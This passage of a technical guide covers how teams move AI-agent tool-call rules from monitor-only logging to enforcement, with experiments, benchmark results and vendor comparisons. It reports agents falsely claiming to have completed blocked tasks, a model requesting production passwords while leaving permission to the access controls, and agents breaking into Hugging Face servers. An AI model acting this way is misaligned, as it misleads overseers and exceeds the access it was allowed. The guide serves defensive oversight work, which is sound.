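The wording of a denial message can determine whether the agent tries again, but a monitor-only trial never uses that message. Zheng and colleagues, whose comparison of checks on stale records appears above, tested the effect of wording separately. They blocked actions that a changed record had made unsafe, then gave four small open models one of four notices. No retry could be safe in any of these cases.

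| What the notice contained | Share of blocks after which the agent tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, plus the current record | 26.6% |
| A precondition had failed, plus the current record | 5.2% |
| Which precondition had failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Each percentage is based on 1,839 cases. Most of the improvement came from supplying the current record and describing the block as a failed precondition. Naming the precondition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

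The models varied widely in how often they retried after a block. When given the current record but only a version notice, Llama-3.2-3B retried after 86.7% of blocks and Qwen3-4B after 1.2%. Larger models may behave differently from both. The experiment also counts every retry as an error, but a refund agent blocked because "the customer has not confirmed" should ask the customer and then retry.

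*LEANGUARD* compares bare denials with explained ones, which name the broken rule and hint at what is missing. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48. Task success was 68.9% with bare denials, 70.9% with explained denials, and 72.7% without a guard. The gain in task success from explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

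Some models barely react to a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse when a question was unanswerable. For three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the refusal raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 24.4% to 83.7%. For the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better on those two, raising it to 17.3%. Declining to answer a question isn't the same as accepting a security rule, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will accept a tool's refusal.

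### Rules whose state changes once calls stop

Rules that depend on call history can mispredict enforcement even if the agent never reacts to a denial. Suppose the shop tests a rule that keeps total refunds in a session below $1,000, and an agent requests refunds of $600, $500 and $300. The figures in brackets are the totals that the rule compares with the limit:

| Refund | Monitor-only log | Enforced, adding up refunds paid | Enforced, adding up refunds requested |
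|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | Allow ($600) | Allow ($600) | Allow ($600) |
| $500 | Would-be block ($1,100) | Deny ($1,100) | Deny ($1,100) |
| $300 | Would-be block ($1,400) | Allow ($900) | Deny ($1,400) |

If the rule adds up refunds paid, the log overstates the denials, because in monitor-only mode the $500 refund goes through and uses up the allowance. If the rule adds up requests, the log is right for these three calls but leaves out retries. An agent that retried the $500 refund twice would push the total past $2,000, and the rule would then deny even a $20 refund. Hourly call limits work the same way.

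Rules that track untrusted data have a similar problem. One rule tested by Palumbo and colleagues stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the organisation once it has read both an untrusted document and sensitive data. Suppose the shop tests a rule against opening attachments from unknown senders at the same time. In monitor-only mode, the agent opens such an attachment, which marks the session as exposed to untrusted data. If the agent has also read customer records, the log then records a violation for every email the agent sends to a customer, perhaps six in an afternoon. Enforcement would have stopped the agent from opening the attachment, so there would have been one denial instead of seven.

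How well the log predicts enforcement depends heavily on whether a failed or denied call changes the state that the rules check. In the retail rules of Palumbo and colleagues, changing the items in an order locks it against further changes, but only if the change goes through. An unconfirmed change that the rules would have denied goes through in monitor-only mode and locks the order, so a later change of address is logged as a second would-be block. *NOMOS* describes a rule under which even a failed attempt uses up the customer's confirmation. After one customer confirmed a booking, the agent's first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent handed her over to a human. In monitor-only mode, the second attempt would have gone ahead, and the log would have shown a single would-be block in what was probably a completed booking.

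A team can correct part of this by recalculating the state from the log without the effects of calls the rule would have denied. In the refund example, this turns the monitor-only column into the column for refunds paid. The recalculation can't show the retries or new routes the agent would have tried after a denial.

The list of tools an agent sees may also differ between the modes. An agent normally starts by asking the gateway which tools exist. Some gateways leave out tools the rules forbid the caller to use, and may do this only under enforcement. An agent that never sees the refund tool won't request it, so enforcement could produce no denials where the log showed 50 would-be blocks, even though 50 customers go without refunds. In that case, even the first would-be block in a workflow does not reliably predict a denial. The gateway's documentation should describe this behaviour, and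 a team can check it by requesting the list in both modes with the same credentials.

Shortening an agent's tool list can affect both security and task completion. Palumbo and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model selects the permitted tools for each AgentDojo task. The rate of successful attacks fell from 25.2% to 4.2%, and the rate of completed benign tasks fell from 79.0% to 72.4%. A task can fail because a tool is missing from the list, without producing a denial in the log.

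### The same tasks unmonitored, observed and enforced

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compares the modes directly using the GAP benchmark, run in February 2026 on six models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents worked in six fields, such as finance and law, with mock tools that returned invented records. In each field, seven scenarios asked for data that the agent should not fetch, and two made legitimate requests. Five of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Testing each scenario with three system prompts, two wordings of the request, three modes and three repetitions produced 17,420 usable runs.

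Unmonitored mode loaded no rules. Observe mode was monitor-only and did not change the agent's prompts or tool results. In enforce mode, the rules blocked forbidden calls, returned denial messages and removed personal data from tool results.

Silent observation had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. With the neutral system prompt, the share of runs that included such an attempt differed between unmonitored and observe mode by at most 2.7 percentage points for every model. This is expected, since the agents couldn't notice the rules, but it confirms that the logging itself didn't disturb the agents.

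Enforcement didn't detectably reduce forbidden attempts either. The largest difference from unmonitored mode was 4.5 percentage points. Each comparison had about 252 runs per group, enough to detect a difference of 10 to 13 points with 80% probability, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

The way the benchmark counts attempts makes a difference between monitoring and enforcement unlikely. A run counts as unsafe as soon as the model attempts one forbidden call, but the model learns about enforcement only after the rules deny such a call. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a denial discourages the next attempt. Cartagena and Teixeira leave behaviour after a denial to future work, though they mention that some models stopped, others tried different tools, and a few claimed to have completed tasks that the rules had blocked.

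With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the leak rate for all six models, by between 6 points for Claude and 31 points for GLM. The researchers counted a leak when a model made a forbidden call and planted personal data then appeared in its answer. Some of the reduction may have come from removing personal data from tool results rather than from denying calls.

The experiment used mock tools and jailbreak prompts, which limits how far its results apply to ordinary work. The tools return everything they hold without checking credentials, and a person trying to trick an agent into revealing medical records has little in common with a customer who wants a refund. Every system prompt, including the unmonitored ones, also told the model to read the reason for any denial and adjust its approach, and an agent without that instruction might behave differently. In one enforced run, Claude recognised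 a jailbreak, reasoned that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission, and requested four production passwords and keys. The rules blocked these requests, but monitor-only mode would have let them through.

### Legitimate requests with other models and prompts

The benchmark's legitimate scenarios are closer to what a shop would see in its log. The rules fired in 147 of 3,887 runs of these scenarios, or 3.8%. Across the six models, the rate ranged from zero for Claude (0 of 648 runs) to 14.2% for DeepSeek, with GLM at 4.5%. The rate was 7.7% when the system prompt urged the model to call tools proactively, compared with 1.8% with the neutral prompt and 1.9% with one that stressed safety.

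Cartagena and Teixeira call these false positives, but some of the calls deserved to be denied. Given a legitimate request to check a single logging setting, DeepSeek read the setting and then made an unnecessary second call for the entire configuration, including passwords.

The rules were the same in all these runs. A team could have tested them with Claude, seen no would-be blocks in 648 legitimate runs, then switched to DeepSeek and found the rules triggered in one run out of seven. The direction of a change can also be hard to predict. In the scenarios that asked for forbidden data, five of the six models made more forbidden attempts when the system prompt urged them to use their tools. DeepSeek made fewer because it called fewer tools of any kind, which the researchers could not explain. A log therefore reflects the model and system prompt that produced it, and a change to either one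 calls for a new trial.

### Measuring the response to a denial

The most direct way to find out what agents do after a denial is to enforce the rule in a test environment. The team sets up a copy of its systems with test data, then runs the same tasks with and without enforcement, using the production model, system prompt and denial messages. Each task needs several runs because results can vary from one run to the next. *LEANGUARD* ran each task once per setting, and its largest model appeared to do worse when denials included an explanation. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without explanations, the run with explanations involved no denials, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

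Palumbo and colleagues ran every task four times in each setting and also reported the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs. In the airline domain, enforcement raised that share from 58.0% to 67.3%. This measure is useful because a rule can leave average success unchanged while making individual tasks less reliable. In both studies a language model played the customer, whereas a real customer may leave if the agent asks them to confirm something a third time.

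Stubbed runs can start from real traffic. The team takes a logged workflow, restores the conversation up to the first would-be block, returns the denial message instead of the tool's result, and lets the agent continue with stubbed tools. Zheng and colleagues did something similar, but only for a single decision after the block. Suppose the log shows wrong would-be blocks in 50 of 1,000 legitimate workflows, and the agent recovers in 60% of the stubbed continuations. The estimated blocked-workflow rate then falls from 5% to 2%. If the stubs always report success, however, every alternative route will appear to work.

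Neither method includes real customers and real tools. To test with both, the team can enforce the rule for a random share of live workflows, leave it in monitor-only mode for the rest, and compare completion rates over the same period. This measurement requires random selection because if the team picks its simplest workflows for enforcement, the rule will seem less disruptive than it is. The team can later use the same setup to widen enforcement in stages.

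The team should assign each workflow as a whole to either the enforced group or the monitor-only group. If each call were assigned separately, an agent could retry a denied refund and succeed because the second attempt fell in the monitor-only group. If customers can return in a new session, the team should assign each customer to one group. If several workflows share a limit, the team should put everything that shares it in the same group.

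If 90% of workflows normally finish, a team comparing all workflows needs about 3,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 88%. It needs far fewer if it compares only workflows with at least one denial or would-be block. This is fair as long as the groups are treated the same way until the first denial or would-be block, so it doesn't work for gateways that filter tool lists or rules whose state carries over from other workflows. Suppose the rule affects 5% of workflows, and these normally finish as often as the others. An overall drop of two points then means a drop from 90% to 50% among the affected workflows. The team would need about 20 affected workflows per group to detect that, which it would get from around 400 workflows in each group.

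The team should use the order and payment records to judge whether a task was completed, since some models report success after a denial. It should also keep the record of every run. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system in which the same verdict can block a call, trigger a request for consent or only produce a log entry, so it would be well suited to comparing the modes. But the paper does not report its comparison, because the archived results conflicted with an earlier table and the records of individual trials were no longer available to check which was right.

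## Deciding when to enforce, and making the switch

A team deciding whether to enforce a rule has to compare the harm from violations that get through while the rule is in monitor-only mode with the harm from legitimate work it would wrongly block. The team can get a rough count of each from the trial log and its labels, but it also has to estimate how much harm each violation or wrongful block would do.

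### What a week of waiting costs

A simple comparison needs four numbers for each rule. The figures below are invented and cover two rules. One forbids agents from deleting customer tables, and the other uses a classifier to deny calls when a customer's message looks fraudulent.

| Per week | Ban on deleting tables | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the rule would stop | 0.005 (one in about four years) | 2 |
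| Loss from each violation | $2,000,000 | $150 |
| Cost of only logging | $10,000 | $300 |
| Legitimate workflows the rule would block | 0.25 (one a month) | 400 |
| Cost of each wrong block | $200 | $20 |
| Cost of enforcing | $50 | $8,000 |

The shop should enforce the ban at once. About 98% of its denials would be mistakes, but each mistake only means that an engineer has to delete an old table by hand. Enforcing a rule is worthwhile if its precision is higher than c / (c + L), where c is the loss from a wrong block and L is the loss from a violation. The ban's precision is about 2%, well above its threshold of 0.01%, while the classifier's is only 0.5%, well below its threshold of about 12%.

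The shop would also learn very little about the ban from a trial. Four weeks of logging would have an expected cost of $40,000 and a 2% chance of recording even one violation. It would probably find one call that the ban would wrongly block, whereas replaying last year's calls would find about twelve without leaving the tables exposed.

A long trial makes sense for the classifier because the shop can use the log to improve it. Suppose that after four weeks a new draft still stops both violations but wrongly blocks only five workflows a week. Enforcing it now would save $200 a week. The violations let through during the trial cost the shop $1,200. Enforcing the first draft over those four weeks would have prevented them but cost $32,000 in wrong blocks.

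The loss from a deleted customer table is hard to estimate, so it helps to calculate how small it could be before enforcing the ban stopped being worthwhile. Here, that threshold is $10,000. The number of violations can change too. A fraudster who discovers that the refund tool pays out will come back, so the shop should decide in advance to end the trial early if it confirms an attack. It can also hold suspicious refunds for a supervisor instead of denying them, which reduces the harm from wrongly flagging a refund and may justify enforcing sooner.

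### When a control only logged

No public incident report appears to describe an AI agent doing damage because a tool-call rule was in monitor-only mode. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since companies rarely publish the settings of their controls. But ordinary computer security has a well-documented case.

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) reconstructs a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March 2021. On 31 March, antivirus software on the employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The software was in monitor mode, so it didn't block them. The attacker began to spread through the network on 7 May and ran the ransomware on 14 May, 44 days after the detection. Staff lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and recovery took more than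 four months.

Blocking the two tools might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker had already secured lasting access to the computer. The health service also failed to act on its alerts. On 13 May, its security provider reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team responded by asking for the servers to be restarted. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning the same day, called in specialists, and prevented the ransomware from running on most of its systems. A log entry showing what a rule would have blocked can therefore protect a company during a trial, but only if someone with the authority to intervene reads it in time.

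The closest published case involving AI agents also depended on a human decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026 about agents in an OpenAI evaluation, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on 41 of its production servers. The alert didn't come from a rule being tested before enforcement, so the case doesn't show what enforcing a particular rule would have prevented.

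### Criteria fixed before anyone reads the log

The people who decide whether a rule is ready have usually written it. They may want to see it in use, or they may put off enforcing it because they fear complaints. One safeguard is to write down the criteria for promotion before looking at the results, a practice researchers call pre-registration. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the study of a fabricated-content detector whose false alarm on star ratings appears in the first section.

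The detector checks the text that Wu's agent system sends to its user. Five fixed tests look for signs of fabrication, such as error messages presented as news, and a language model then reviews anything they flag. In shadow mode, the verdicts only appear in a report. In enforcing mode, they also lower quality scores and alert a person, but they never block anything.

Wu set three conditions for switching to enforcing mode:

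1. No systematic false-positive pattern remains unfixed.
2. The detector has at least one confirmed true positive, or the trial period has passed without any verdict.
3. A day without alarms costs almost nothing in calls to the language model.

Wu fixed the first run's false alarm before the trial period began. The detector raised no alarms during the 26-day trial, from 30 June to 25 July 2026. Wu checked the three conditions on 24 July, found them all met, and switched the mode the next day.

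Wu planned a 14-day enforcing period but could count only 12 days. Wu excluded one day because the setting that recorded the mode went live partway through it, and lost another because the computer was off. The detector gave no verdicts in those 12 days, so its precision was zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a result as undefined, which ruled out treating the lack of false alarms as 100% precision. A later count included 56 more enforcing-mode entries, none with a verdict.

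The paper is inconsistent about when the rules for analysing this period were fixed. Its abstract says before the period began, but the main text says 31 July, several days into it. According to the main text, nobody had read the data by then.

Twenty-six clean days are also too few to rule out false alarms on as many as about 11% of days, or roughly one day in nine. This limit comes from the calculation behind the 3/n bound, at 95% confidence and assuming that days are independent. The 68 later entries lower it to about 3%, although Wu added a sixth test to the detector during that period.

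Another possible explanation for the silence is that the detector misses most fabrications. In offline tests, it caught all six known cases, each of which had a test written for it, but none of four new ones. The second condition accepts a period without verdicts, so a detector that could never fire would meet all three conditions. AWS's signal for promotion, a count of zero decision flips, has the same weakness.

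The study covers one person's system and a detector of bad output, so it doesn't measure how often tool-call rules fail. Wu also built the detector and judged its results, with Anthropic's Claude as a collaborator. But the method carries over to tool calls, and a team can tighten the conditions. For the fraud classifier, preventing two violations a week at $150 each is worth at most 15 wrong blocks at $20 each. The shop could decide before the trial to promote the new draft if the log shows no more than eight wrong blocks in a typical week. If the errors are independent, the 95% upper limit on the weekly rate is about 14.4 with eight wrong blocks and about 15.7 with nine. The shop should also require the rule to catch several planted violations, because a rule that cannot fire would otherwise pass the trial.

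### Checking that the switch works

Before changing the mode, Wu traced the setting and found that it never reached the detector, because the program that started the detector didn't load the file containing it. The detector had been in shadow mode only because that was the default, and changing the setting would have left it there.

After Wu repaired this, enforcing mode still had no effect, because the system added the detector's verdicts to its list of problems after preparing the text from which it calculated quality scores. According to the daily report, the verdicts affected the scores, but the scores were identical to those in shadow mode. An audit found the fault on the first enforcing day. Normal operation might not have revealed it for months, because the detector produced no verdicts during that time.

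A tool-call rule can fail in the same way. If the shop marks a rule `ACTIVE` in AgentCore but leaves the engine on `LOG_ONLY`, the configuration for the rule looks right and every refund still goes out. The most direct check is to make a forbidden call on purpose:

1. Before promotion, request a refund just over the limit on a test order, with payment going to an account that the shop owns. The refund should go through and appear in the log as a would-be block.
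2. After promotion, send the same request through the same gateway with the same credentials. It should return a denial.
3. Look in the payment system's own records to confirm that no money moved.
4. Request a refund that the rule should allow, and confirm that it goes through. Otherwise, a gateway that blocks everything would pass the test.

The test request has to follow the same path as a real one. An alert in Wu's system was supposed to report when the language model was unavailable. It searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but its automated test passed because the test supplied the phrase itself.

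Test calls also need a label that keeps them out of the trial's statistics. Wu found that automated tests had been adding about three invented failures a day to the production record for roughly two months.

A successful test shows only that a rule works on the route tested. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that a data-loss rule should have kept from it. The rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders but apparently worked elsewhere, so an administrator who tested it on an email in the inbox would have found nothing wrong. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to a statement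 quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. At the refund desk, a thorough test would cover every tool that can pay a customer, including those that issue refunds, store credit and vouchers.

### Enforcing in stages

Even a careful trial does not show how agents and customers will react to real denials. Enforcing the rule on a small part of the traffic first limits the damage while the team finds out. If enforcement would stop 2% of legitimate workflows, a first stage of 100 workflows has an 87% chance of including at least one that gets stopped, and about two customers would be affected. If a shop with 10,000 workflows a day enforced the rule on all of them at once, it would fail about 200 customers on the first day.

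A team can introduce enforcement in stages. If it starts enforcing one rule at a time, it can tell which rule caused a drop in completed refunds, although rules that depend on each other have to change together. It can also start with one agent, preferably one whose users are employees who will report problems, or add a condition that limits a rule to a pilot group of customers.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, already released its software in stages in 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes four: new code went to a location that served only Cloudflare's employees, then to some non-paying customers, then to three locations with a mix of customers, and finally to the whole network. The process took hours or days. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

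On 2 July, Cloudflare sent a new firewall rule to its whole network in "simulate" mode, its name for monitor-only mode. The rule contained a search pattern that needed so much computation that it used up the processors handling web traffic. Websites behind Cloudflare returned errors for 27 minutes, and the company's traffic fell by as much as 80%. The automated tests had checked which requests the rule matched but not how much processing it needed. Even though a monitor-only rule doesn't alter decisions, it is safer to deploy it in stages, because a slow rule at a gateway can delay every agent behind it.

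After the outage, Cloudflare decided to release firewall rules in stages too, but it kept the option of a worldwide release during an active attack. Agent rules need a similar exception, because while the shop enforces a fraud rule for only a tenth of its customers, a fraudster can use an account among the other nine-tenths.

Rules about call history can also disrupt sessions that are in progress when enforcement starts. If the shop starts enforcing a $1,000 session limit on refunds at noon, an agent that has paid out $1,200 since 11:50 will have every further refund in that session denied. The shop can avoid this by applying the rule only to sessions that start after noon.

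### Rollback

Wu could return the detector to shadow mode by changing one setting, and gave this as a reason for promoting it without a confirmed true positive. Cloudflare's plan for undoing a rule change required running its full build process twice, which took too long in an emergency. Cloudflare instead relied on a switch that turned off the entire firewall worldwide.

Staff proposed using the switch at 14:02, 20 minutes after the rule went out, but couldn't sign in to the internal control panel because it depended on a Cloudflare service that was down. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They turned off the firewall at 14:07, and traffic recovered by 14:09. A team whose administration tools are reached through the agent gateway could lock itself out in the same way, so it should keep a separate route to the switch and rehearse using it.

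Returning a single faulty rule to monitor-only mode is better than deleting it, because the rule keeps logging and the other rules stay in force. The team should decide beforehand what will trigger this change, for example a fall of two points in completed refunds or three confirmed wrong denials in an hour. Otherwise, people who have spent a month on a rule may keep finding reasons to delay.

Rolling back a faulty rule doesn't undo its effects. The team still has to find the sessions where the rule wrongly denied refunds in the log and issue those refunds. If the rule allowed refunds it should have denied, the shop may have to ask customers to return the money.

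### Denials with a way to appeal

Some wrong denials will remain after any trial, and the people affected need a way around them. The experiments on wording suggest that a useful denial gives the agent a reason and the next permitted step. It also gives a person a reference number and somewhere to appeal. The support desk should know about the message before customers call about it. When Microsoft standardised the message that Copilot shows after a data-loss rule restricts content, it advised administrators to inform their support teams.

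An exception should cover as little as possible. A supervisor might allow $640 for order A-1042 until the end of the day. If she exempts the agent from the limit instead, the exemption could still be in force next year, when nobody remembers the order. The approval has to come from a person and reach the policy engine by a route the agent can't write to, since an agent that could approve its own exceptions could bypass the rule.

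Appeals also provide labels for calls that the trial didn't include. If supervisors grant 45 of 50 appeals in a month, the rule probably needs rewriting. A low number of appeals is harder to interpret, because some customers shop elsewhere instead of appealing.

### Testing again after a change

A promoted rule was tested with a particular model, prompt and set of tools, and would-be block rates can vary widely between models. Changes to tools can break a rule more abruptly. If a new version of the refund tool expects `amount` in cents, a limit of 500 denies every refund over $5. If the developer renames `process_refund` to `issue_refund`, a ban that names the old tool no longer matches anything, and the denials stop, which looks like an improvement on a dashboard.

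*Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a blocking control, a quality gate that compared the number of rated items in a report with the number of items the system had read. A change in the report format made this comparison meaningless. Four months later, the gate rejected and discarded a correct report, so the user received only an alert.

After a tool changes, the team can replay its saved regression cases through the updated mapping and repeat the deliberately forbidden call. This takes minutes. After the model or system prompt changes, the rule needs a new trial, and the team can get the traffic for it by giving the changed agent a small share of the work. The existing rules should normally stay enforced during the trial, because switching them all back to monitor-only mode would remove protection just when the agent's behaviour is least familiar.

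Content security policies on websites show how much maintenance this can involve. A policy tells the browser which scripts a page may run, so any change to a page's scripts can make its policy out of date. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues) traced the policies of 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018 through the Internet Archive. Airbnb changed its enforced policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017, and throughout that period the policy accepted scripts from any site with an encrypted connection. Airbnb settled on a policy that limited scripts to listed sites more than three years after its first report-only policy.

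### Rules that never leave monitoring

Of the 10,000 websites, 449 used report-only mode to test a policy for restricting content. More than half of these never enforced any policy afterwards. Roth and colleagues put the number at 251 (56%) in their introduction and 233 (52%) in their detailed results. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) repeats the 56% figure. Only 130 sites (29%) went on to enforce a policy of the kind they had tested.

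Not all of the other sites were neglectful. A site used the trial correctly if it dropped a policy after learning from its reports that the policy would break its pages. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, tried 29 versions of an enforced policy before going back to report-only mode in September 2018 and giving up in November. The count also includes sites that began testing shortly before the data ended and may have enforced a policy later.

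Under DMARC, an email authentication standard, the owner of an internet domain publishes a record that tells receiving servers how to treat messages that falsely claim to come from that domain. With the setting "none", the owner can receive reports but doesn't ask servers to quarantine or reject anything. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) reports a scan of 280.3 million domains, of which 15.9 million had a DMARC record. The share of records set to "none" had fallen from 67.7% to 55.5% in a year.

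Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found that 398,597 of the most visited websites had a DMARC record in June 2026, and that 51.4% of these were in monitor-only mode. A count from a single day can't show whether some of them had tried enforcement and gone back to monitoring, so it doesn't establish Report URI's claim that they "never left" that mode. The company publishes its data, but it sells monitoring for browser policies and so has an interest in the subject. It also found that controls improved steadily when infrastructure companies could turn them on by default, and lagged when each site had to keep configuring them.

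Outside pressure can also get owners to act. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), since 2018 Dutch central-government projects have had to adopt DMARC or publicly explain why they haven't, and more than 95% of central-government domains now have a DMARC record, whether or not they enforce it. Denmark went further in 2023 and required public bodies to tell servers to reject forged mail. Adoption there is reportedly close to complete.

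Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for agent rules, and the comparison with email and browsers holds only in part. A domain owner may not know every company that sends mail on its behalf, and a website may load scripts from dozens of advertisers. A shop can list its agents' tools much more easily. It also has a stronger reason to move on to enforcement, because it bears the loss from a fraudulent refund itself, whereas forged mail mainly harms its recipients. But agents' behaviour can change with every new model. In all these cases, switching on monitoring takes little effort and removes the immediate pressure to do anything else.

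A team can follow the Dutch approach by giving each monitor-only rule an owner and an end date. When the date arrives, the owner enforces the rule, deletes it, or records why the trial needs more time. A rule meant only to raise alerts can stay in monitor-only mode indefinitely, as long as the team lists it as an alert, assigns someone to read it, and doesn't count it among the controls that protect the refund tool.

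## What vendors and open-source projects offer

To test a new rule while still enforcing its existing ones, a team needs a product that can put a single rule in monitor-only mode. Some products can only apply that mode to every rule at a gateway or every call from an application. Products also differ in what they log during a trial, and a team that reads the wrong log can conclude that a rule would block nothing when it would block a great deal.

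### Four controls compared

The controls in the table below all check tool calls against rules and can let a call run even when the verdict is deny. The table is not exhaustive, because other security companies also sell controls for agents.

Two of the four controls belong to Google Cloud's Agent Gateway. The first is a set of access rules, which determine the tools and services an agent may reach (Google Cloud, *Set up Agent Gateway*). The second is a set of rules written in plain English, which a language model applies to each proposed tool call (Google Cloud, *Configure semantic governance policies*). The third control is AI Guard, from the monitoring company Datadog, which checks calls from inside the application (Bordeau, Mola and George, *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*). The fourth is AgentCore, from AWS.

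| | Google, access rules | Google, plain-English rules | Datadog AI Guard | AWS AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it checks a call | Gateway, on the way to the tool | Gateway, in the model's reply that proposes the call | Inside the application | Gateway, on the way to the tool |
| What the switch covers | All access rules at the gateway | All plain-English rules at the gateway | One service in one environment | The engine at one gateway, or one rule |
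| Default | Enforced if the mode is left out | Enforced if the mode is left out | Not described | Engine enforced |
| What a trial logs | Requests the rules would deny | A verdict and a reason for each tool call | Safe or unsafe, with reason tags | Matches and decision flips |
| Are decision flips counted? | Not described | Not described | Not described | Yes |
| Can it replay recorded calls? | Not described | Not described | Not described, but users can test typed inputs | Through AWS Greenlight, in preview |
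| Status and date | Gateway generally available, June 2026 | Built-in metrics in preview, August 2026 | Preview, in an undated announcement | Generally available, March 2026 |

"Not described" means that the guides and the announcement named above don't mention the feature. Google or Datadog may document it elsewhere.

A product may be generally available while parts of it are still in preview. Kevin and Alexandra (2026) announced the general release of Agent Gateway in *Apigee Bytes*, a newsletter about Google's API products, but noted that it supports only agents on Google's own Agent Platform. A version for Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud is in limited preview, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*. The built-in metrics for plain-English rules reached preview on 15 August 2026, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).

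### A refund limit in Google's access rules

A Google access rule can't enforce the refund desk's simplest rule, a $500 limit. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists what an access rule can test about a tool call, including the tool server, the method, the tool's name and four labels, such as whether the tool is read-only or destructive. The list doesn't include the call's arguments, so an access rule can block an agent from using `process_refund` entirely but can't check the refund amount.

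The shop would have to write the limit as a plain-English rule or connect its own policy engine. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes the second option, in which the gateway sends each request to a service the customer runs, which can read the whole message, including the amount. The shop would presumably have to build its own monitor-only mode, since Google's two dry-run settings are part of Google's own engines.

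The four labels can also go out of date. A call doesn't usually include them, so the gateway looks them up in a registry, where somebody entered them when registering the tool server. If a developer later adds a delete function to a tool labelled read-only and nobody updates the registry, a rule that permits read-only tools will also permit the deletion, and a trial won't report it as a call the rule would have blocked.

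### From DRY_RUN to enforcement in a Google tutorial

Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, one of the hands-on tutorials that Google calls codelabs, takes an access rule from trial to enforcement. Its agent answers questions about public statistics with the help of Data Commons, a Google project that collects public datasets. The Data Commons server has two tools: `search_indicators` finds out which statistics exist, and `get_observations` fetches the numbers. The rule permits only the first:

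```
api.getAttribute('iap.googleapis.com/mcp.toolName', '')
  in ['search_indicators', '']
```

The rule lists the empty string because an agent has to open a session and request the tool list before it can call a tool, and those requests don't name one. If the rule listed only `search_indicators`, it would block those requests and the agent couldn't use either tool.

The tutorial has seven main steps:

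1. Create the gateway and connect it in `DRY_RUN` mode to Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP), the Google service that evaluates access rules.
2. Register the Data Commons server and a set of common Google services.
3. Deploy the agent so that its outgoing requests go through the gateway.
4. Add the rule.
5. Ask the agent two questions and read the gateway's log.
6. Give the agent access to three Google services, which collect telemetry, host the language model and look up project details.
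7. Switch to enforcement and ask two more questions, one of which needs the forbidden tool.

The trial proves useful in step 6. Under enforcement, the gateway blocks any request that no rule permits. If the tutorial had enforced the rule right after step 4, the agent couldn't have reached its own language model. The log from step 5 lists the addresses the agent contacted, including those of the three services, so the reader can permit them before the gateway blocks them. A refund agent might similarly depend on a currency converter that nobody remembered to register.

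The same log is a poor place to look for calls that the rules would block. In the sample output, every request made in dry-run mode has the result `ALLOWED`, even those to the three services that the agent isn't permitted to use until step 6. Although the sample might come from a later run, this field probably records what the gateway did with a request, not what the rules would have decided. If so, searching the gateway's log for `DENIED` during a trial will find nothing, even if the rules would block many calls. According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, IAP reports disallowed requests to Cloud Audit Logs during a dry run, so that is a better place to search.

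The tutorial's query also sorts requests by address, and both Data Commons tools share one address, so a call to the forbidden tool looks the same as a call to the permitted one. One of the two trial questions called for comparing life expectancy and economic growth across the BRICS countries, which presumably required `get_observations`. A later query in the tutorial adds the tool's name, which a real trial would need from the first day.

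The tutorial then switches to enforcement because the agent's requests succeeded in dry-run mode. But a dry run doesn't block anything, so the requests would have succeeded under any rules. This hardly matters in a tutorial, but a team that followed the same reasoning would move every rule it wrote to enforcement.

### One question, two denials and a stray entry

After the switch, the reader asks the agent which data topics exist for Peru, and it answers using the permitted tool. The reader then asks it to compare diabetes levels in Peru and Slovakia. The agent searches for the statistic and tries to fetch the numbers, but it is refused and leaves its answer incomplete.

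The sample log for the second question contains three entries for `get_observations`:

| Order | Status | Result | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 (forbidden) | `DENIED` | `get_observations` |
| 2 | None | `ALLOWED` | `get_observations` |
| 3 | 403 (forbidden) | `DENIED` | `get_observations` |

Google explains that the gateway writes an entry like the middle one when it closes the connection after a refusal, and that no call ran. Because the entry looks like a forbidden call that got through, anyone who counts results without checking the status codes would conclude that the rule fails a third of the time.

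The two denials are also one more than the number of failed questions, probably because the agent tried again.

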